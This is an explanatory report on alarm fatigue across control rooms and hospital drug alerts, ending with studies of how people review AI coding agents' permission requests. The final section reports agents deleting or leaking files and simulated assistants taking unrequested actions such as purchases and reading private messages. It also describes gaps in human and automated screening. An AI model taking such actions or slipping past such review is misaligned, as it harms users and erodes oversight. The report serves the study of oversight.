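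The first row of the table is the steady-state target of one alarm every ten minutes. At that rate, the operator has 80% of the hour left for running the plant, and few alarms have to wait. The target would be hard to defend as a limit on what people can do, since the students responded as quickly at ten alarms as at one, but it makes sense as a limit on how much of an operator's day alarms should take up. Thirty alarms an hour is five every ten minutes, the average that Reising and Montgomery give for the HSE survey. Operators there cannot have spent two minutes on each alarm, since that would have taken the whole hour. Many alarms probably received a glance or less, which would fit a finding by Kragt and Bonten (1983), cited by Stanton, that only 7% of alarms led an operator to act.

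The 80% rule can allow long delays during upsets. At 49 seconds per alarm, ten alarms in ten minutes amount to a utilisation of about 82%. If that rate continued, the average alarm would take about four and a half minutes to clear, according to the formula. The first alarms in a ten-minute burst would clear faster, because the queue would not have had time to build up to its average length. But Foord notes that engineers often set an alarm so close to the point at which the plant shuts itself down that the operator has hardly any chance to act first. A plant with alarms like these would need a limit below the rate at which operators fall behind.

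### What 37 consoles achieved

For the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of companies around the control-system maker Honeywell, Reising and Montgomery compared alarm rates at real plants with the EEMUA targets. They collected 90 months of data from 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants, and defined a console as the part of a plant that one operator normally runs. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median was 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the target of less than one, and about a quarter were in the "manageable" range of one to two.

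The upset target was much harder to meet. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms. Two came close to the target, with no period above 20, but the researchers had not recorded when upsets occurred, so these two may have had few or no upsets that month. The other 35 all peaked above 30, and 24 of them had at least one period with more than 100.

The steady-state result has two opposing biases. The monthly averages include start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies, which makes steady running look worse than it was. But companies had data ready mostly for their better consoles, so the consoles in the sample are probably better than those in the industry as a whole.

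The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reprints far higher figures from the software company Matrikon. The averages are six alarms per ten minutes in oil and gas, nine in petrochemicals and eight in power, with peaks of 180 to 350. These figures deserve some caution because the same table gives power plants 2,000 alarms a day, which would be about 14 every ten minutes instead of eight, and because Matrikon sells alarm software and benefits if the problem looks large. Still, both these figures and the consortium's survey show peaks many times higher than averages.

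A high average can also come mostly from a few alarms. The Energy Institute, a professional body, describes a petrochemical plant in which nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity. One of them sounded 921 times in a week, or about 132 times a day. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, so this alarm alone would have made up more than 90% of that allowance.

### Alarm floods

Plant upsets produce alarm floods, commonly defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, because one event can trigger many alarms. When a reactor stops, flow, pressure, level and temperature all leave their normal ranges, and each has its own alarm. Engineers usually set alarm limits for normal operation, so even a plant that is shutting down correctly can set off hundreds of alarms. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, states that hundreds often occur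 in the first several minutes after a nuclear plant trips. Stanton cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute for a major nuclear incident.

The queueing formula assumes random, independent arrivals, so its results are far too optimistic for a flood. Long-term averages can also hide a flood. Suppose an operator receives one alarm every 20 minutes, half the rate that EEMUA allows, during a month that also includes a flood of 275 alarms in 11 minutes. The average for the month would be 0.56 alarms per ten minutes, and the console would comfortably pass the steady-state test.

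After a lightning strike, staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* Investigators estimated the rate at more than one every two or three seconds. Meanwhile, liquid was building up in a vessel that should have held mostly gas, and several operators failed to notice. In the last 11 minutes before the vessel overfilled and the plant exploded, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms.

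At the 49 seconds per alarm that Reising and colleagues estimated, those alarms would have taken about 225 minutes to handle. The two operators had 22 minutes between them. Even at the speed of the professionals in the pipeline simulator, they would have needed about two hours. They could not have handled every alarm properly, so the outcome depended on which ones they happened to look at. The system gave them little help in choosing, because it showed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, including many that were only informative, and did not set the safety-critical ones apart.

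HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes besides the alarms: a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, displays that gave no overview of the process, a plant modification that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have been more likely to notice the rising liquid, but they might still have struggled to work out why it was rising. The explosion caused about £48 million of damage, and a court fined the owners £200,000.

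On 25 September 1998, explosions at the Esso gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found, among other things, that operators routinely ignored alarms. Yet the plant's average alarm rate was ordinary. Andrew Hopkins, whose book *Lessons from Longford* describes the accident, puts the normal load at three or four hundred alarms a day, or 2.1 to 2.8 every ten minutes. That is about the same as the average for the 37 consoles, and EEMUA's table would rate it as only possibly over-demanding. If several operators shared the alarms, each had fewer to handle.

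Hopkins also reports 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute, during what seems to have been a separate incident. Esso's own investigators made that count, so the company had evidence that its alarm system could overwhelm its staff. The two sets of figures suggest different problems. Operators can read a few hundred alarms a day, so if they ignored them it was probably because most did not matter, as the false-alarm experiments would predict. They could not have kept up with 8,500 in a shift even if every alarm had been important.

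Companies also tend to staff for average conditions. Foord describes the first Channel Tunnel fire, in which too few operators were on duty to carry out every step of the emergency response in time, because managers had set the numbers for normal operation. The procedure first required the operator to check that the fire alarm was not false, which added to the delay before anyone told the train driver.

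### What operators do in a flood

During an alarm flood, operators usually silence the alarms and stop reading them. Foord, who has worked as a consultant to the process industries, says that operators who have no time to read the messages press the "acknowledge all" button, put a sock in the horn or find another way to suppress it. According to the Energy Institute, operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute soon abandon the alarm list to reduce stress and try to solve the problem without it. This rate equals EEMUA's threshold of 100 alarms in ten minutes.

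Bransby and Jenkinson open their report with a fictional story, reprinted by Foord, about an operator called Reg. They based his use of the alarm system on events that operators had reported to them and on one plant shutdown that they watched. After a reactor trips, more than 30 alarms a minute sound for 20 minutes while Reg tries to keep the rest of the plant running. He keeps silencing the alarms without opening the alarm list, because he needs the screen for diagrams of two plant areas. When he finally opens it, the list is eight pages long and more than half of the alarms are high priority. He pages through without acknowledging them individually and misses a tank's high-level alarm in the middle of the fifth page. Gas then escapes and ignites.

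Ignoring the list was reasonable for most of Reg's story. He knew what had tripped, he learned more from the diagrams than he would have from the messages, and he saved part of the plant. Experienced operators seem to work this way even with far fewer alarms. In a 1972 study by Duncan, cited by Stanton, seven alarms came up at once, and a skilled operator never appeared to use more than four of them, and often only one. This works as long as the operator is right about the problem, but they can miss a second, unrelated fault, like the one on the tank, because the alarm list may be the only clue to it.

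*Chemical Engineering*, a trade magazine, argues that averages, medians and other performance figures become meaningless once operators get more alarms than they can handle, because managers can no longer be sure that operators are attending to the alarms that matter.

Most companies leave operators to work out for themselves how to handle too many alarms. Foord reports that when he and others asked organisations about this, they almost always said that they had high alarm rates and that their training did not cover what to do about them. Operators keep using some of the methods they invent long after an alarm flood has ended. At one plant that processed liquefied natural gas, an alarm could not sound again until someone had reset it by hand, so operators deliberately left irritating alarms unreset, with no formal record that those alarms were out of use.

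## What happens when alerts are removed, ranked or made impossible to skip

Hospitals with too many alerts have tried switching some off, letting only the serious ones interrupt, changing their design or who receives them, and blocking dangerous orders. Clinicians have often accepted a larger share of alerts afterwards, but this is weak evidence that they are paying more attention, and there is even less evidence that patients are safer.

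### Removing alerts

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, used a table from the vendor First DataBank that grades drug interactions from mild to contraindicated. Until January 2014, the software warned about all but the mild ones. Clinicians accepted very few of these alerts, so the medication safety team turned off alerts for intermediate interactions, expecting this to remove about three-quarters of all interaction alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

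The share of orders that raised at least one alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that clinicians erased rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The researchers also hoped that clinicians would take more notice of other kinds of alert. One window could list many alerts in identical type, so the researchers could not tell which alert had persuaded a doctor to erase an order. They therefore looked separately at orders that raised only one alert.

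| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug interaction** | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| **Duplicate drug** | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| **Allergy** | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

Clinicians accepted the remaining interaction alerts almost twice as often, but their acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts did not change and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell. If removing nearly 15,000 pop-ups had restored clinicians' attention, they should have accepted more of the other alerts too. The cut may have been too small for that, since about one order in six still raised an alert. Most of the remaining single alerts were duplicate warnings, which appeared whenever a doctor reordered a drug the patient had received in the past 24 hours. Duplicate warnings became more common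 as single alerts because many had previously appeared alongside an intermediate interaction alert.

The hospital also lost some warnings that clinicians had acted on. On single-alert orders, clinicians accepted 223 fewer interaction alerts over the five months, or about three every two days. They also had 14,756 fewer of these alerts to clear, or 66 for each acceptance lost. Nobody knows how many of the 223 orders were dangerous. Knight's team did not measure patient outcomes or check whether First DataBank had graded the interactions correctly, and they could not tell whether a doctor who erased an order placed it again later.

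Removing alerts about less risky drugs can also leave many patients without a warning. Knight and colleagues cite a study by van der Sijs and others of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Warning only about the drugs with the clearest risk would not have made the alerts more accurate, and it would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous rhythm. One reason is that the danger doesn't depend only on the drug.

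Deciding which alerts to remove is therefore difficult. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* advises hospitals to review common, low-value alerts that staff often override and to consider removing, editing or demoting them. A high override rate helps identify candidates, but it is not a sufficient reason to remove an alert, since doctors also override justified ones, as they did in Seoul. According to *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts*, van der Sijs and colleagues warned against switching alerts off only for experienced doctors, because experts still make mistakes when they are distracted or forget something.

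### Why the acceptance rate rises by itself

Suppose a hospital raises 1,000 interaction alerts a month, 200 severe and 800 moderate. Doctors accept 20 of each kind, and then the hospital switches off the moderate alerts. The table shows what happens if doctors respond to severe alerts exactly as before, and if they pay more attention to them.

| | Alerts | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
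| **Before: severe** | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| **Before: moderate** | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| **Before: all** | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| **After, same attention** | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| **After, more attention** | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The acceptance rate more than doubles in both cases. In the first, doctors respond to the remaining alerts as they did before, and the rate rises only because the hospital removed the alerts they dismissed most often. This selection effect appears whenever doctors accepted the removed alerts less often than the remaining ones. In both cases, doctors change fewer orders than before. To change as many, they would have to accept 40 of the 200 severe alerts, twice as many as they used to.

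Selection could explain the whole rise in acceptance at Bayview. The old records did not separate severe from intermediate alerts, but suppose that about 4,461 of the earlier interaction alerts were severe and that clinicians accepted 3.9% of them, as they did later. They would then have accepted 223 of the 14,756 intermediate alerts, or 1.5%, which is plausible. Removing the intermediate alerts would have raised the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9% with no change in anyone's behaviour. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found no improvement had they been able to compare severe alerts alone.

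A better test of attention is to follow a fixed set of alerts before and after the change. In the example, the hospital would check whether doctors still accept 20 severe alerts a month or now accept 30. It could also track types of alert it had not changed, as Knight's team did with duplicate and allergy alerts. Even if attention does not recover, removing alerts may be worthwhile because it saves time. If each pop-up takes ten seconds, Bayview's clinicians saved about 11 minutes for each acceptance they lost. That is worthwhile if the lost warnings were trivial, but not if a few of them would have prevented serious bleeding.

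The same effect can mislead the developers of AI agents. If an agent stops asking about routine actions, users will probably refuse a larger share of its remaining requests, even if they read them no more carefully than before.

### Ranking alerts by severity

Ranking, or tiering, keeps all the alerts but lets only the serious ones interrupt. A hospital might show a severe alert in a pop-up and a minor one as a line of text the doctor can ignore. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared past records from two hospitals that checked orders for drug interactions, only one of which ranked the alerts. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital with ranking and 34% of them at the other, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

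This comparison largely avoids the selection effect, because it concerns the most severe alerts at both hospitals. But the 100% figure may not show how doctors responded to a warning. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built its own ranked system, in which doctors could not order a drug pair in the top tier. If the hospital in the study used that system, which seems likely, doctors had to accept these alerts. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways that affected the rates.

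Later evidence is not much stronger. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022) reviews 60 articles on what makes clinicians accept alerts. It does not pool their results because the studies' methods were too different. Only nine studies tested a deliberate change, and three dealt with ranking.

The first study found that clinicians had higher odds of accepting more severe alerts (odds ratio 1.74), but they might have done so without any ranking. The second study found that acceptance rose after a hospital ranked its alerts, but it covered at most 200 alerts. In the third, prescribers became four times as likely to accept an alert. But the hospital had also changed how the alerts looked, which patient data they used and how long the software treated two drugs as overlapping, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from ranking.

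Another hospital in the review used the patient's latest potassium result to set the severity of alerts about drugs that raise potassium. The number of alerts fell from 1,461 to 89 and the acceptance rate rose from 24.4% to 87.6%, but the number of accepted alerts fell from about 356 to about 78. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the other 278 or so changes were necessary. If they were unnecessary, the new rules spared doctors more than 1,300 alerts and some patients a needless change of drug, but if many were necessary, the rules let real problems through.

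Ranking also fails if the top tier contains many false alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts its software classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021. Almost half of these alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The study attributes false alerts partly to the software, which looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period and did not use patient information such as heart tracings.

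Ranking alerts also requires deciding what counts as severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* lists five considerations chosen by experts: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, what the clinician could do about it, which patients are at risk and how good the evidence is. A vendor's table usually cannot settle all five, because the probability of harm depends on the patient. A dangerous interaction placed in a lower tier by mistake gets less attention than it would have had in an unranked system.

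### Changing the design or the recipient

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies to find which designs led prescribers to accept alerts. The most common alternatives to a plain pop-up were ranked alerts, buttons that made a common correction in one click (such as halving the dose), and a requirement to give a reason for overriding. None of these appeared to raise acceptance. Only role tailoring appeared to, which means sending different alerts to different staff, usually with some going to pharmacists instead of prescribers.

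Hussain and colleagues first had to deal with differences in how studies count acceptance. Some studies count clicks on the alert's "accept" button. Others search the patient's record for any later change to the prescription, so they also count cases where a doctor dismisses the alert and then lowers the dose. In three studies that used both methods, the second gave much higher rates: 41% instead of 26%, 66% instead of 40%, and 47% instead of 18%. Hussain and colleagues did not count a promise to monitor the patient as acceptance, because an earlier study had found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases.

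They therefore compared only the 22 studies that had searched patients' records. In 15 of these, pop-ups interrupted prescribers, who accepted the alerts less often than prescribers in the other seven did. Four of the seven sent alerts to pharmacists, two used fax or post, and one let prescribers start a check themselves. A comparison of so few studies from different hospitals cannot rule out a moderate benefit from ranking or shortcuts. The seven also mostly dealt with particular problems, such as antibiotics or doses for patients with kidney disease, which may have made their advice easier to accept.

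Pharmacists can judge whether an alert matters for a particular patient, which is hard for software. They can also choose a good moment to raise it and suggest an alternative, and Hussain and colleagues think politeness may play a part. But part of the higher acceptance rate is the selection effect again. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes a pharmacy team that reviewed 1,554 critical alerts and contacted physicians about 594 of them. The physicians accepted 423 of these proposals, which is 71.2% of the proposals but 27% of the critical alerts. The pharmacists may not have made physicians more willing to listen, but they did spare them the other 960 alerts.

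Studies that count prescribing errors avoid this problem, since removing useless alerts cannot by itself reduce errors. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts sent to pharmacists, includes a randomised trial of alerts based on laboratory results. The dose was wrong or the drug should have been avoided in 33% of cases with alerts and 49% of cases without. In another study, pharmacists dispensed eight dangerous drug pairs at a 31% lower rate after alerts began. That study had no randomised comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

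Sending alerts to pharmacists takes up their time and can overload them too. At one hospital in the 2022 review, pharmacists accepted 4.9% of interaction alerts, and 15.6% after the hospital switched some off. At the teaching hospital with the very severe alerts, pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. That is about 40 reviews for each change to a patient's treatment. A second reviewer checking cases that a first reviewer has passed will usually find few problems, and so has the same difficulty with rare targets as the people searching X-ray images.

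### Blocking the order

A hard stop is an alert that blocks the action and that the clinician cannot dismiss with a click. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a hard stop that they ran with colleagues at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. Taking the two drugs together greatly increases the risk of bleeding. Pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who prescribed both, but some went ahead anyway.

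The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either the existing phone calls or a new alert. The alert blocked the order and displayed instructions to stop the other drug first, or to call the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could also bypass it by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Because of these two exceptions, the researchers called it a "nearly" hard stop.

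Clinicians in the alert group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the control group, the computer recorded each order that would have set off the alert, and clinicians did not reorder within ten minutes after 20 of 148 such orders (13.5%). At that rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders without the alert, so the block seems to have stopped about 85 more. Few alerts in ordinary use have an effect this large.

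Four patients in the alert group had their treatment delayed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm. But the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after six months. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

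The board's decision doesn't prove that the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar did not know how many patients had bleeding that the block could have prevented, and say that finding out would require a further review of patients' records. But the alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay. The trial may also have counted some of these delays as successes, because its main outcome was whether the clinician refrained from placing the order again within ten minutes, whether or not the patient needed the drug.

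A false alert that a doctor can dismiss costs her a few seconds, but a false hard stop can leave a patient without treatment. Let *p* be the share of blocked orders that really are dangerous, *L* the loss from letting a dangerous order through, and *D* the loss from delaying a sound one. If doctors would otherwise have gone ahead with all of these orders, a block does more good than harm only if

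*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If a delay is a tenth as harmful as a dangerous order, *p* has to be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the earlier drug example, 1.9% of the software's alerts were real, which is far below that threshold. Making exceptions quick to get reduces *D*, but it also makes the block easier to evade.

Evasion may partly explain why the effect in Philadelphia weakened. Clinicians responded as the researchers wanted most often in the first three months and less and less often after that, although the alert group still did better than the control group at the end. The 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it between three and four times each on average, too few for much habituation. Clinicians may instead have learned from one another how to get past it.

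A hard stop doesn't have to block treatment. In one primary-care study in the 2022 review, doctors could not close the patient's chart until they had dealt with the alert. A block at that point delays the doctor's paperwork rather than the patient's medicine. Acceptance rose, although the study covered only 179 alerts and the acceptance rate was 9.5%. An AI agent waiting for approval can similarly do other work if its next steps don't depend on the answer. When they do, each needless request holds up the agent's work, much as a false hard stop holds up treatment.

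### Whether patients benefit

Getting clinicians to accept more alerts is meant to prevent harm. Two reviews from 2025 seem to disagree on whether it does.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies of all kinds of prescribing alerts, and 58 (84%) found that alerts improved prescribing. Only ten or 11 studies (the paper gives both numbers) measured what happened to patients. Seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter stay in intensive care. In another, infections after surgery rose when a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of antibiotics, although the rate stayed within acceptable limits.

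The number of favourable studies doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and many of these studies were weak. Only 13 were randomised trials. Eight of those (62%) found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the other 56 studies (89%), only 12 of which allowed for seasonal changes. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish disappointing results. Interaction alerts improved prescribing in only five of the ten studies that isolated their effect. One of those five was the Philadelphia trial, which ended early because of its effects on patients.

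In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed only randomised trials and prospective controlled studies of software that checks for drug interactions, up to the end of 2024. They found eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing (odds ratio 2.08), though the confidence interval of 1.01 to 4.27 only just excludes no effect. The odds of the harmful interactions that the alerts targeted were 14% lower, but the interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the results are compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to a moderate harm.

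Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference was not statistically significant. One study found that hospital stays were three hours shorter, which Holbrook and colleagues call minor and possibly irrelevant. The other review counts a shorter stay as a benefit, though its evidence may come from the same trial.

The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the larger review, alerts about doses, allergies and laboratory results improved prescribing in most studies, but Holbrook and colleagues excluded these alerts. Both reviews found that interaction alerts change prescribing somewhat. There is little evidence that these changes protect patients, perhaps because many interactions rarely cause injury, because pharmacists and nurses already catch the worst errors, or because the alerts that doctors accept are not the ones that matter most.

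Neither review shows whether patients do better when a hospital cuts its alerts or persuades clinicians to accept more of them, because most of the studies compared alerts with no alerts. A trial that could answer this would have to be large. If medicines injured 2% of patients and better alerts prevented a quarter of those injuries, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it randomised whole wards or hospitals, as it probably would to stop clinicians in one group from learning from the other. Acceptance rates are much easier to measure, since the software records them automatically.

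## How carefully people review permission requests from AI agents

Research on permission requests from AI agents is far newer than research on hospitals and control rooms, and most of it concerns coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Developers approve nearly all of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so this could be appropriate, but in one large test people also approved most of the clearly dangerous ones.

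### How a coding agent asks

A developer gives the agent a task, such as reorganising the login code of a website. A language model chooses the next step and writes it as a command. A separate program, called the harness, compares the command with rules set by the manufacturer and the user. If the rules call for approval, the harness displays the command and waits for the developer to approve it, reject it or tell the harness to stop asking about commands of that kind. The harness then returns the command's result, or the refusal, to the model, which chooses another step. The approval request is escalation in the strict sense, because the agent cannot carry out the proposed action until a person decides.

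A session with an AI agent can run to hundreds of steps, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to request approval by default for every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) and every file change. In April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products on the market requested approval while they worked, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* estimates that a single reorganising task can trigger dozens of requests.

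Permission requests can be hard to read. Zhong and colleagues reproduce one from OpenAI's agent Codex, whose user wanted to replace one word in a file. The request showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The user could also choose to stop seeing such requests, but that choice covered every later use of the same editing command, on any file.

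### Approval rates

In March 2026, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's August post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic counted the requests or over what period, so the difference may not be a real change. If it is, users may have become less careful, or the models may have proposed fewer commands that anyone would refuse. The mix of users may also have changed, since Anthropic introduced automatic screening of commands in March and some users switched to it.

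Approving most requests can be correct, just as overriding most alerts can. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them.

The 97% rate also covers only requests that still reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and 62% had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The rate therefore leaves out some of the least patient users, whose unreviewed commands count as neither approvals nor refusals.

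### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

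Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of rare targets, whereas 86% of these testers failed to refuse the command. One likely reason is that the people in the search experiments knew what to look for, while the testers did not know that their approvals were being tested.

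Declining attention explains only a small part of the result. About 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session still approved it. If all testers had done as well as this group, they would have caught about 180 commands instead of 143. A limit on requests per session would not have helped these testers much, unless they had already stopped reading after the first few requests.

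The decline may be partly an artefact. The post does not say whether the researchers chose the moment of the planted request at random. Testers who click through quickly reach more requests in the same time, so those who had already answered 50 may have been less careful from the start. Given the overall rate of 13.6%, this group, which caught 5%, can have included at most about 30% of the testers. A group that size would have caught about 15 commands.

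The testers also risked little by being careless. The code was not their own, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a folder, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making automatic screening the default. The screening blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review would hardly have increased the number blocked.

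Developers probably do better than this in their own work. If they noticed only 13.6% of the commands they would want to refuse, a 3% rejection rate would mean they would want to refuse about 22% of all commands, which seems too high for routine programming. Still, some harmful commands get through. Anthropic had a model grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the harmful commands may also have run without a request, under permissions the user had granted earlier.

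In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he had doubts about the screening, which still missed 11% of the planted commands, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that it resists attacks. No outside team appears to have repeated the planted-command study. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the screening when the stakes are high, and the study did not measure how well a careful reviewer would do.

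### An independent experiment

The closest independent test is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which had no funding from an employer or institution. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

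One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their task was easier than the one Anthropic's testers faced in several ways. Seven of their 18 requests deserved refusal, while Anthropic's testers had one such request in a long session. Each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, and participants had just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want to control. Some of the apparent errors were probably differences of opinion. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as excessive. Without that action, the group blocked 68% of the excessive actions.

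A second group of 44 people received only ten requests because a model had already approved eight necessary actions. All seven excessive actions remained, so the share of requests that deserved refusal rose from 39% to 70%. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with eight in the first group, but blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly fewer than the first group. The difference in blocking rates could easily be chance, but the result does not support the idea that people judge requests better when a system sends fewer and chooses them well. Sending fewer requests might have a stronger effect in longer sessions, since 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone.

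The remaining 35 people first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that came back to them as requests, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The comparison is not entirely fair, because participants who chose "never" blocked those actions automatically and so dropped out of the count, leaving the more permissive ones. Even with the automatic blocks included, this group stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions.

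Some participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where they had said before the simulation that the assistant should never do something, then put that kind of action under "ask". All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to how much their review prevents.

### What developers say they read

Developers say they review permission requests more carefully than the planted-command study suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers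 think the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring".

About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain wider powers over the computer, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is reasonable triage, much like that of the Swedish emergency staff who confirmed serious alarms quickly and let minor ones wait. However, people who review this way can miss a harmful command that looks routine.

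Developers who review their agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its permission requests carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers rated how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

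Developers who knew about the risks reviewed requests less carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of some other worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more independence were also less careful with the requests they still received.

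The "at least one" of seven kinds measure is easy to meet, since someone who approves web searches without reading them may still read every deletion request. The sample is also not representative. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. These developers may simply be more cautious, but Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a reviewer something concrete to check.

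### What the request leaves out

Even a developer who reads every word of a command may not know what it will do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 105 reports, one cause was how users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including a few of the 80, the request had not given enough information for a sound decision. For example, approving a request to run a file called setup.py, a routine step in installing software, authorises whatever code the file contains.

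Most of these users therefore never saw a request to misjudge. That fits the large number of Claude Code users who switch the checks off. But we cannot tell from public reports how often review works. Developers rarely report refusing a bad command, and those who let an agent run unsupervised are probably more likely to have a serious failure to report.

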